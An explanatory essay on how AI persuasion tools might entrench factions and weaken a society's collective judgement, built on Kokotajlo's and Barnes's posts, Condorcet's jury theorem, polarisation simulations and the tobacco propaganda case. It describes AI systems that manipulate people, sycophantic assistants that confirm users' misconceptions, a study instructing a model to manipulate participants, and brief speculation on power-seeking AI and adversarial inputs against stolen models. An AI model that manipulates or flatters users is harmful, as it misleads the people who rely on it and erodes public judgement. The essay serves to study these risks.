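# AI persuasion tools, tribal information environments and the decline of collective judgement

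## The argument that persuasion tools weaken a society's judgement

A persuasion tool is any system that helps its user change other people's beliefs or behaviour. The term covers the software advertisers use to compare two versions of a message, the algorithms that order a news feed, and chatbots that argue a case. Since 2020 some AI researchers have argued that progress in AI will make such tools more useful to factions, meaning groups that share an ideology or a political identity. They argue that a society in which many factions use these tools will get worse at working out what is true. They call this a decline in collective epistemology, which is how well a society as a whole forms true beliefs, corrects its errors and notices problems.

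Much of the concern is about timing, because if AI brings serious new dangers, societies will have to recognise and handle them with whatever judgement they have at that moment. Most of the argument is in two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI: Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) and Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Both authors said openly that they were guessing.

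### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, without giving them reasons they can inspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) uses "persuasion" in this broad sense, covering both the rational and the manipulative kind.

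The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses an example to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. If he gives her reasons that she can weigh and reject, he is using rational persuasion. If he makes her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, a tactic commonly called gaslighting, he is manipulating her. Philosophers still don't agree on a definition that covers every case. Some accounts centre on bypassing reason, others on trickery and others on pressure, but each misses some cases. Nagging, for instance, involves no trickery, yet most people would call it manipulative.

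A persuader who states only true facts but chooses them with care is harder to classify. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna withholds certain facts about foetal development because Bob would probably count them against her strongly pro-choice position, and she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she has still manipulated Bob, because he never agreed to argue on those terms and the tactic works only as long as he does not know about it.

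Breakey allows large exceptions. A speaker who runs out of time, or who puts the strongest points first, is not manipulating anyone. A trial lawyer, politician or salesperson is not manipulating listeners who have good reason to expect a one-sided case. A chatbot that a campaign openly presents as its own resembles the politician, and voters can discount what it tells them. The exceptions do not cover a general assistant that people take for a neutral source if its operator has instructed it to leave things out.

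Experiments on real models run into the same difficulty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent information or deceive. The model argued for only one side in both conditions, and even the control group read information cards that favoured one option. The researchers call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative and ordinary persuasion may both have contributed to it. They found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

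So counting a system's lies and tricks is a poor way to measure its influence. It may also be a poor way to measure harm, since, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, even rational persuasion can end badly when people lack some important information. The argument about factions does not depend on manipulation, because a faction could keep its members just as well by showing them only facts that are true and favourable to it.

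### Kokotajlo's six kinds of tool

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published his post on 20 November 2020, some months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a system that could write passable prose. He listed six kinds of persuasion tool.

Campaigns and advertisers already had what he called analyzers: focus groups, demographic data, and A/B tests, in which a campaign shows two versions of a message to two groups and keeps the one that works better. Feeders, the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see next, were just as familiar. He included search engines among them because they steer even people who look for answers on their own. He thought biased selection was a much bigger problem than fake news.

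Chatbots and coaches depend on language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and hold a conversation. Developers then give it further training, called post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people find helpful or that change people's minds. Kokotajlo imagined firms tuning chatbots to hold the attention of millions of daily users, and someone then retraining them to convince those users that a certain government is good or a certain ideology true. A coach suggests what its user should say next to the target, based on the conversation so far and everything the user knows about that person. In May 2021 Kokotajlo added a real precedent to the post, a New York Times tool for persuading people to get vaccinated.

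His remaining two kinds are drugs that make people suggestible and the "Imperius Curse", named after a Harry Potter spell. The drugs might work alongside a coach or a chatbot, though he had little more than rumours to go on. The Imperius Curse is an input that gets its target to grant a request or even switch sides in a conflict. He presumed that no such input would work on humans. AI systems are more exposed, because an attacker who steals a copy of one can use huge computing power to try sequences of inputs on it until one works.

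Kokotajlo did not rank the six kinds of tool, but in a later exchange he doubted that chatbots would ever become a big deal and said that other kinds were the best persuasion tools. Most experiments since then have tested the kind he gave less weight. The studies with human participants that Akbulut and colleagues review all concern language models that write messages or talk to people.

### Why the tools might outpace defences

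Persuasion tools and the defences against them had both been improving for years, and Kokotajlo did not claim to know which had improved more. He gave ten reasons, which vary considerably in quality, for thinking that the tools might start to outpace the defences.

The historical support for this argument is thin. The advantage has shifted back and forth between weapons and armour, so it could also shift between persuasion and its defences. Some people blame the printing press for Europe's wars of religion and radio for the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century. It also seemed to the argument's proponent that collective judgement had got worse over the previous decade, despite Wikipedia and search engines, but he offered no measurement of that decline.

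The stronger reasons concern how the tools learn. Many persuasive strategies work only after long refinement on a particular sort of person, which takes more attempts than any human persuader gets but is possible for a system with access to millions of conversations. In his example, which uses invented numbers, such a system might pick out people who become flustered when they have to defend a certain prejudice, advise a sympathetic change of subject at that moment, and return with the real argument a week later, when half of them would go along with it instead of a tenth. Language models had also made it easy to estimate a person's ideology, and developers can train a system to change whatever they can measure. Feedback would come faster too. Past propagandists waited for slow and noisy signals while the public grew wise to them, whereas a modern tool can adjust constantly to the whole population.

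He also argued that research into drugs and other strong means of persuasion is expensive and unethical and may fail, which could be why few people have attempted it since the CIA's MKUltra experiments. As the cost falls, somebody may try, make rapid progress and attract richer imitators. He added that a tool could matter without being overwhelming. He thought it would be a big deal if an analyzer made a faction's messages spread at a 10% higher rate, or if a coach made its user's requests 30% more likely to succeed.

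A hopeful reply to this argument is that if every side of a debate has powerful software for making arguments, the side that is right may win more often. Kokotajlo considered this possible but not probable, because two decades of internet use and data analysis had not brought it about. That is weak evidence, since the internet changed many things besides the quality of argument, and no software in those years could write the best case for a position on request. He did think that people might bring about the hopeful outcome in some areas by setting the rules of debate.

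He marked the post as speculation. He expected the tools to progress slowly and gradually, defences to improve somewhat, and collective judgement to deteriorate on net, though not massively. He had not ruled out more extreme outcomes. He put the probability that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, at 5%. About a year later, a reader drew up a list of predictions in the spirit of the post and compared it with events. He objected that two years was much too soon and that he was thinking of something like five, which would be at about the present date.

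### The five premises

Kokotajlo did not number his steps. In order, they come to this:

1. AI makes persuasion stronger. A persuader who uses it moves people's attitudes further, or moves as many people for less money, than one who does not.
2. The added strength reaches people outside the laboratory. Enough of them receive such messages in daily life, and attend to them, for the effect to add up.
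3. Factions use the tools, on their own members as well as on outsiders, and become entrenched. Their members grow less likely to leave or to revise their beliefs.
4. Richer actors with more data gain most, because they can build better tools and improve them faster.
5. A society divided in this way attends less to emerging risks, which are dangers that are new or growing and on which most people have no settled view.

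The rest of the argument depends on premises 1 and 2. A system that changes minds in a paid experiment has no effect on public life if hardly anyone outside the experiment listens to it. Entrenchment and inequality can each occur without the other. In the original post, which compares ideologies to species in an ecosystem, unequal access to the tools leads to fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became stickier, and that stickiness alone would damage debate and leave a society without sources that several parties trust. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number. Premise 3 can therefore support the argument even if every faction has equally good tools. Premise 4 alone supports a different worry about power, that better advertising, scams and state propaganda bring more money and influence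 to whoever controls them.

Premise 5 connects the complaint about politics to safety, and it is the premise Kokotajlo argues for least. He observed that ideological conflict suppresses science and prevents compromises that would benefit both sides, and he inferred that a society in such a state would be slower to notice and solve problems in general, including those posed by AI. The inference is plausible, but some societies have fought bitterly over religion or class and still built sewers and vaccinated their children.

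Defences could weaken each of the five premises. Developers can train models to refuse manipulative requests, platforms can label automated accounts, people can learn to distrust machines that flatter them, and public bodies can watch for new dangers regardless of factional disputes. The argument requires persuasion tools to outpace all such defences combined. Because both are changing, this is harder to establish than a claim about either alone.

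### Existential risk factors and the title of the post

Kokotajlo considered persuasion tools an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes human extinction, or an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, more likely. Conflict between ideologies has led to religious wars, labour camps and genocide, and he thought it even more harmful when people have large new problems to recognise and solve together. He also thought a decline in collective judgement might make a third world war, revolutions and terrorism more likely.

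The post's full title is *Persuasion Tools: AI takeover without AGI or agency?* AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, and agency means the pursuit of goals. One reader wondered why AI systems without goals would want to take over anything, and remarked that the post really described a risk factor, or a way for some humans to concentrate power. Kokotajlo replied that the title's phrasing had been a mistake. He could no longer remember his reason for it, but suspected he had been thinking of a point of no return, after which nobody can reduce the risk from AI. A takeover by machines is the best-known example, but an ideology that used AI tools to cement its own rule might also bring about that point. In the same discussion, he was still willing to count it as a non-central case of takeover when people keep using persuasion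 tools on themselves and so grow more certain of what they already believe.

### Barnes's version

Barnes, an AI safety researcher who drew heavily on ideas from fellow researcher Carl Shulman, started out more sceptical. She thought people probably overrate the effect of social media on opinion. Political canvassing in the United States appeared to have little or no effect. Only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda she found were small, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. She also had an evolutionary reason to expect small effects. Ancestors who were easily persuaded by strangers would have fared badly, so a short exchange with an untrusted party should rarely change what people do in important matters.

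Persuaders have always had little time with each individual. A spouse or close friend probably changes a person's views far more than any advertisement does, but no campaign can give every voter a persuasive companion. Barnes thought that AI might come close to doing so. Her definitions therefore describe relationships of trust and have little to do with single messages.

| Level of persuasion | Barnes's test | Her probability |
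|---|---|---|
| Highly competent | A person knows that they are talking to an AI avatar which can show them realistic fake images and videos and may be lying. They talk for as long as they like. With a probability of about one half, they then trust it more than other sources, at that moment and for the next few days. | 15% |
| Moderately competent: companion | A person may talk freely to an AI persona tailored to them. With a probability of about one half, after some months they have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its controller decides which opinions it conveys. | 30% |
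| Moderately competent: assistant | A person uses a tailored assistant that is reliable on everyday matters they can check. With a probability of about one half, they also turn to it on matters they cannot check, let it filter their news, and become locked in to the product. | 30% |

The percentages in the last column are Barnes's estimates of the chance that roughly $100 million of effort, on top of general progress in machine learning, would make each kind of persuasion possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. They are not forecasts that companions will sway elections, and she described them as "very made-up numbers". She thought that once AI systems could plan this way, the main danger would be a system that seeks power for itself, with manipulation as one of its methods. She expected the underlying technology, conversational AI and lifelike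 avatars, to be well developed by about 2026.

As part of her argument, Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would pay for five million hours of conversation, or 30 million ten-minute chats. After each chat, the participant can report what they now think, and a developer could train a model on those reports. Barnes recognised the weakness in this method, since what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe a month later or what they act on.

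She also described how the same outcome could arise without propagandists. Asking raters whether an answer convinced them is easier than checking whether it was correct, which takes an expert. A company that trains its assistant on customer ratings will therefore tend to produce one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms their existing misconceptions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If this happens on a large scale, people could become entrenched without any faction intending it, and premise 3 would hold in a form that Kokotajlo had hardly considered.

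Barnes rated the threat overall as "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which developers build a capable AI system that pursues aims at odds with human interests. That figure treats persuasion as separate from alignment, but the two overlap, so the comparison depends on how one divides them. She wrote that it might be equally reasonable to say that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in a quarter of the catastrophes that resemble alignment failure. Her post sketches pessimistic, central and optimistic futures at five and ten years. She also had the impression that people who worried about epistemic decline in the past had mostly been wrong, and she wanted a somewhat higher burden of evidence for this worry than for others.

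In a long reply beneath the post, one commenter objected that even Barnes's moderate level was more extreme than the danger required. The commenter described a more mundane 2026, without companions or charming avatars, in which one censor with AI assistance does work that once took hundreds or thousands of people, and propaganda made with the latest tools moves its audience twice as far per hour as similar material did in 2020. The commenter thought this world would still be dangerous, because ideologies with access to the new tools would spread and become more dogmatic at the expense of those without. Barnes's definitions focus on people who trust one AI system above their friends and newspapers, while the commenter would look first at what ordinary propaganda costs and how much it changes opinion.

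## Collective epistemology: how a society gets things right or wrong

Kokotajlo and Barnes both worried about a society's judgement, which can go wrong even when each member reasons well. That judgement also depends on who talks to whom, whom they trust and what information reaches them. A country full of careful readers will be badly informed if they all see the same misleading selection of facts.

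Poor individual reasoning can also help a group find the truth. A scientist who keeps testing a theory that looks hopeless may be reasoning badly, but she keeps it alive long enough for her colleagues to find out whether it was right. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) use Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks's term "independence thesis" for the general claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies such cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* explains, philosophers can judge social practices and institutions by how well they lead to truth, as they have long judged individual methods of reasoning.

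### Five functions that can fail separately

To get a question right, a society must gather evidence, pass it on, weigh it, and correct its mistakes. It must also decide what to attend to, since nobody can look into everything. Any of these can fail while the others work.

In the 1950s, researchers gathered good evidence on the risks of smoking, but passing it on proved difficult. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, recount how doctors in New York showed in 1953 that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. The tobacco companies' own research had also linked smoking to health risks, but the companies set out to distort what doctors, journalists and politicians heard about the evidence.

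The weighing of evidence has failed, or at least stalled, in the long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Physicians on both sides want to help their patients and read the same articles, as O'Connor and Weatherall describe, but each side dismisses the other's evidence. Correction can fail even without hostility. If every doctor gives up on a new treatment that is better than the old one, nobody produces the results that would show it. A sound warning may also circulate freely while hardly anyone has time to read it.

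Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) came to the subject from crisis planning, in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. The Alan Turing Institute published their report five weeks before Kokotajlo's post, and he listed it as related work. They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. They saw four sources of trouble:

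- Adversaries, and "blunderers" who do harm without meaning to, can interfere with public decisions more easily than in the past.
- Abundant information spreads attention thin, which rewards whatever grabs attention at the expense of what is true.
- Insular communities that reject any challenge to their views form quickly and last.
- New technology makes it harder to tell whether a source deserves trust.

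Seger and colleagues warned against fixing such problems one at a time, because fixing one can make another worse. For example, teaching people to distrust unfamiliar sources protects them from adversaries but also makes an insular community harder to reach.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote can be far more reliable than any of the voters. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter must have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistake must not make another's any more likely. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

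If 1,001 people answer a question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, an average of about 551 will answer correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer answer correctly, which is more than three standard deviations below the average. So the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now let the same people stop judging for themselves. They divide into three blocs of practically equal size, and everyone in a bloc follows the same cue, such as a party leader or a newspaper. Each cue is right 55% of the time, and the three cues err independently of one another. The majority is now right whenever at least two of the three cues are right, and the probability of that is

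0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57.

Each citizen is still right 55% of the time, but the majority's error rate has risen from under one in a thousand to more than two in five. A researcher who tested the citizens one by one would not detect this change. For the three blocs to do as well as the independent crowd, each cue would have to be right about 98% of the time.

Much weaker conformity does similar damage if those who conform all copy the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classical model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose each of the 1,001 people has a one-in-five chance of copying a leader who, like them, is right 55% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 44%, and the majority will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.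 When the leader is right, that chance rises to 64%, and the majority is almost certainly right. The majority therefore does no better than the leader, even though most people decide for themselves.

Real voters are never fully independent, because they share evidence, concepts and habits of thought. Even with a secret ballot, two people who have never met can make the same mistake after reading the same bad report. A chatbot that millions of people consult would be another common influence. A newer version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for common influences and assumes only that they help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups still do better in this version, but the majority's reliability levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points the right way.

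A group can sometimes become more accurate by giving up some independence. On a technical question where laypeople can only guess, 1,001 independent guesses are collectively no more accurate than a coin toss, while three blocs following experts who are each right 90% of the time would reach the correct answer in about 97% of cases. Deliberation also makes people's judgements more alike, but may still improve them by giving each person information they lacked. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for everyone doing their own research, but it supports the narrower claim that a group's judgement suffers greatly when its members give up independence without becoming more accurate themselves. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, and in many political disputes people disagree about what would count as one.

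### How honest researchers can polarise

The jury theorem takes people's judgements as given. Philosophers of science study how judgements form by simulating small communities whose members run experiments and share the results. O'Connor and Weatherall started from a model that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later adapted to science.

In a basic model of how a group learns, doctors choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Treatment B is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each doctor starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how probable she thinks it is that B is better. In every round, doctors with a credence above 0.5 give B to, say, ten patients, and the others use A. They share the results and update their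 credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Only results from B change their credences, because they already know how well A works. Every run ends in agreement, usually on B, but sometimes early bad luck convinces everybody that B is worse, and the mistake is permanent because nobody tests B again.

O'Connor and Weatherall changed one thing: doctors now trust a colleague's results less the further that colleague's credence is from their own. Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill, and H is the hypothesis that B is better. Jill updates by a rule for uncertain evidence, known as Jeffrey's rule:

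new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E)

Here new P(E) is her confidence that the result really occurred as Ian reported it. The model sets this at

new P(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)),

where d is the distance between their credences, m is how quickly distrust grows with distance, and P(E) is how likely Jill thought such a result before Ian said anything. If they agree completely, d is zero and she takes his word for it. Once d × m reaches 1, she believes in his result only as much as she would have without hearing from him, so the report leaves her where she was.

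In one of their examples, Ian starts at 0.6 and Jill at 0.3. Ian tries B ten times, it succeeds seven times, and he moves up to 0.88. Jill would have moved to about 0.68 if she fully trusted his result, but she discounts it and reaches only 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, yet the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, and she will discount his next result more heavily.

Some doctors stop learning from any of their colleagues. If m is 2, a doctor ignores any colleague whose credence differs from hers by 0.5 or more. A doctor still below 0.49 when all the others have passed 0.99 will stay there, because she ignores their evidence and, since she prefers A, produces none of her own about B.

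Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in lasting polarisation, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the error. They advise against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings chosen. A run also counts as polarised even if only one doctor disagrees with all the rest, so the label doesn't imply an even split. More importantly, the doctors polarised even though they all saw every result and wanted the same outcome, with no lies, censorship or filter bubbles. The stronger the distrust, the larger the share who ended up believing the falsehood. In a harsher version, where doctors treat results from colleagues whose beliefs differ greatly from their own as a reason to believe the opposite, the sceptics become nearly certain of the falsehood.

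*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) applies this approach to several questions at once to investigate how polarised beliefs might come to correlate, as they do in political factions, whose members tend to agree on many largely unrelated questions.

The split is permanent only if people give no weight at all to evidence from those whose beliefs are far enough from their own. When doctors always give such evidence a little weight, they eventually agree, although with m at 1 this took two or three times as long as it did without distrust. Simulations cannot show whether real partisans ignore the other side entirely or only give its evidence less weight, so this has to be tested in experiments.

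Trusting everyone equally would not help either. In a model by Holman and Bruner, one member of the community produces biased results, and the others do much better if they can learn to discount a source whose results look improbable. O'Connor and Weatherall propose a more laborious rule, being wary of sources whose results keep differing from most other people's. Scientists who follow it judge colleagues by their data and ignore their beliefs, which may protect the scientists from being misled without splitting the community. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group of researchers review the evidence, since each camp might trust people whose views are closer to its own than the other camp's are.

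### How to mislead with true results

The researchers in that model are all honest. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner studied what happens when someone is dishonest, using the tobacco industry as their case. In December 1953 the heads of American tobacco firms agreed to use science to counter the scientific evidence against smoking. In 1954 the committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favouring the industry and questioned the rest. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were sound, but they helped the industry by drawing attention to another cause of the disease.

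The model adds policy makers and a propagandist to the community of scientists. The policy makers do no research. They begin sceptical of B, with an average credence of 0.25, listen to some of the scientists and update on everything they hear. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policy makers only those that make A look better. He does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

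The misleading results he uses arise by chance. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, B will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26% of studies. Twenty scientists testing B will therefore produce about five such studies in every round. With 100 patients per study the share falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 to less than one in a thousand.

Over a wide range of settings, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's credence in the next round is roughly

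B(next) = Y_P × Y_S × B(now),

where Y_S, the scientists' pull, is always above 1 and Y_P, the propagandist's, is always below it. If the product is less than 1, belief in the truth sinks a little further with each round. A long scientific debate then makes things worse for the public, even though, in Zollman's earlier work, slow agreement often helped the scientists themselves by stopping them from settling on a theory too soon.

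Policy makers are harder to fool when they consult more scientists, when studies are large, and when one of the two options they are comparing is much better than the other. Adding scientists to the field doesn't help if each policy maker still listens to only a few of them, and it often does harm because the propagandist then has more misleading studies to pass along.

A propagandist can also pay for his own research and publish only the results that suit him. He then does best to run the smallest studies he can. With enough money for 1,000 patients, a single large study would almost certainly favour B and be useless to him, but 1,000 studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures he could publicise. A bigger budget helps directly here, as one would expect from Kokotajlo's fourth premise. But sharing other people's results is often more effective. It costs less and is harder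 to detect, and a large scientific community working on a hard problem produces plenty of results to share.

Weatherall and colleagues found a milder version of the effect without a propagandist. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to present controversial issues in a balanced way. In the model, a journalist who provides this kind of balance by reporting one result for each side in every round makes the policy makers learn considerably more slowly. They still approach the truth, because results in favour of B are stronger on average, but they never do better than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

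Kokotajlo thought biased selection was a much bigger problem than fake news, and these simulations partly support this view. Checking each claim would not expose the propagandist, because every result the propagandist passes on is real. The same would be true of a chatbot that cited only accurate studies but did so selectively.

### What the models leave out

The agents in both models are perfect Bayesian reasoners who want the same thing and face one question with one right answer. The communities in the polarisation study had at most 20 members. The policy makers in the tobacco model never suspect that someone has selected the evidence for them, and the propagandist has no rival. Real audiences often discount a lobbyist, and campaigns usually have opponents, so both simplifications probably exaggerate the propagandist's power. Leaving out loyalty, pride and the wish to be proved right probably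 understates it. Nobody knows the net effect of these omissions, and one cannot use the results to forecast what will happen in any actual country.

Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone cannot establish that propaganda delayed action on smoking. For that they rely on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who worked from the industry's own documents. They do claim that their model is realistic enough to describe something that could happen. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) makes a weaker claim for a related model, in which people lean towards what their neighbours do. Its "how-possibly" result is that a preference for conformity might also produce stable polarisation. Distrust and conformity lead to the same visible outcome but call for almost completely different remedies, so we cannot choose a remedy just by seeing that a society is polarised.

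### Measuring a decline

Checking Kokotajlo's impression that collective judgement had deteriorated in the decade or so before his post would require comparable measurements from the beginning and end of that period. Seger and colleagues recommended in 2020 developing methods for monitoring changes in epistemic systems, which suggests that satisfactory ones did not yet exist. Each of the five functions has some plausible indicators, all with their own weaknesses.

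| Function | What one could track | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | How often findings hold up when other researchers repeat the study | Researchers may repeat only the studies they already doubt |
| Passing it on | The gap between what specialists agree on and what the public believes | The gap also widens for a time whenever specialists learn something new |
| Weighing it | Whether people trust accurate sources more than inaccurate ones | Someone has to rate the sources, and factions will dispute the ratings |
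| Correcting errors | How long a refuted claim survives in public debate | Errors that nobody has found yet are missing from the count |
| Deciding what to attend to | The time from a first credible warning to a serious public response | Warnings look credible in hindsight, and people forget the false alarms |

Detecting a decline in collective judgement would require measuring both what individuals know and how correlated their errors are, for instance by testing whether someone's answer to one factual question predicts their answer to an unrelated one. In the example with the three blocs, a survey of individual knowledge alone would show no change while the majority's judgement collapsed.

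Polarisation is a poor substitute for any of these measures. If everybody believes a falsehood and half of them learn the truth, the society becomes both more polarised and better informed.

There are reasons to doubt Kokotajlo's impression. In *Exploring epistemic security*, published in International Security Journal, Seger observes that it has never been easier to make good information accessible, and that in this respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever. She adds that people must also be receptive to the information. Society may well have become better at gathering and sharing evidence but worse at weighing it, and there is no agreed way to combine these changes into an overall rise or fall. The internet has also made public many odd beliefs that people used to share only with friends, so a decade could look worse than the one before without being worse. And the tobacco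 industry misled the public long before news feeds existed. Kokotajlo himself told a reader that science, business and sports betting seemed to tend towards truth on the whole, while religion and politics did not.

More recent warnings do not settle the matter. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, a report for the British think tank Demos, Seger (2026) describes epistemic security as increasingly hard to defend, pointing to realistic fake content and growing distrust of governments and traditional news media. But distrust is a bad sign only if those institutions deserve trust. The report grew out of workshops in which experts worked through hypothetical crises, as *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, published by Tech Policy Press, explains. Such exercises can uncover weak points, but they do not compare the present with the past.

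Collective judgement may be a cause for concern even if it has not declined. In *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Seger (2023) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs to prepare for the dangers it faces is rising. She says her argument does not depend on the present state of affairs being dire or on threats getting much worse. A society could judge as well as it did in 2010 and still fall short because its problems have become harder.

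## Tribal information environments and what feeds do to them

People use the word "polarisation" for at least four different things, and a society can have one without the others.

Ideological polarisation is growing distance between groups' positions on issues, such as the right level of taxation. Affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their positions. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A common score is the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one.

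Sorting means that people's opinions and identities line up with their party. In a hypothetical town, half the people want higher taxes, and each of the two parties draws equally from both camps. If people switch parties until one holds everyone who wants higher taxes and the other holds everyone else, the parties end up completely opposed on taxes although nobody has changed their mind. A researcher who compared only the parties' average positions would wrongly conclude that people's opinions had moved apart.

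People can also disagree about whom to believe. In a tribal information environment, people judge claims mainly by the group the source belongs to. This kind of disagreement is probably the most serious of the four for collective judgement, because it removes the means of settling other disagreements. A trial can settle a dispute between two groups about a vaccine only if both would believe the people who run it. Dislike alone need not have this effect, since football fans who loathe each other still accept the same final score.

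### Bubbles, echo chambers and trust

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) draws a distinction that shows why distrust is harder to cure than ignorance. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends all work in the oil industry may never hear the case for a carbon tax. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside, so a member may read the opposing newspaper every morning and see only further proof that its journalists lie.

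Nguyen argues that mere exposure to evidence can shatter a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. A small calculation shows how. Let r be the probability that a source is right, and suppose it is equally reliable whether the claim in question is true or false. When the source reports that the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r).

Two groups each think a claim is 50% likely to be true, which is odds of one to one, and then hear the same source report that it is true. One group thinks the source is right 80% of the time, so it multiplies its odds by four and ends at 80%. The other thinks the source is right only 40% of the time, so it multiplies its odds by two thirds and ends at 40%. Neither group has made an error of reasoning. If the source sends five such reports, and both groups take its errors to be independent, the first group reaches 99.9% and the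 second falls to about 12%.

People in a bubble are like the first group before it heard anything. They would believe the report if it reached them, so delivering it is enough. For people in an echo chamber, r is 50% or less. At 50% the report changes nothing, and below that every further report moves them in the wrong direction.

Trust in a source can diverge in the same way. Suppose two people both think a source is equally likely to be good (right 80% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). One of them is 90% sure of a claim and the other gives it 10%. The source then reports that the claim is true. The believer raises her probability that the source is good from 50% to about 60%, while the doubter lowers his to about 34%. They now disagree about the source as well as the claim, so they will also read its next report differently. O'Connor and Weatherall had to assume that their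 simulated doctors distrust colleagues who disagree with them, but here the distrust follows from Bayes' rule and a prior disagreement.

The two people's estimates would converge if both could check some of the source's claims, such as weather forecasts. Leaders of an echo chamber can prevent even this by predicting that outsiders will attack them, because each attack then looks like a successful prediction. Nguyen concludes that careful reasoning does not free members, who may have to rebuild a whole system of beliefs to escape.

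### Whether partisans reason badly

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, thinks that real partisans, unlike the people in the calculation, do not reason perfectly, and that they have an understandable motive. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends their friends and colleagues can do them serious harm. People therefore tend, without noticing, to assess evidence in whatever way keeps them in good standing with their group. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition.

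In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of invented results. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The large number 223 makes the cream look effective, but only 75% of its users improved, against 84% of the others. For other participants, the same figures counted cities where crime had fallen or risen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On the gun ban, their skill helped them far more when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate partisans were also the most divided. If that is right, teaching people to reason better could increase political division.

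The finding about skill has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative US sample. The finding is also hard to interpret, because people who scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely might be protecting their identity or might just be drawing on what they already knew. A woman who has good grounds for believing that gun bans reduce crime should carefully check a table that suggests the opposite, just as she would check one suggesting that smoking prolongs life.

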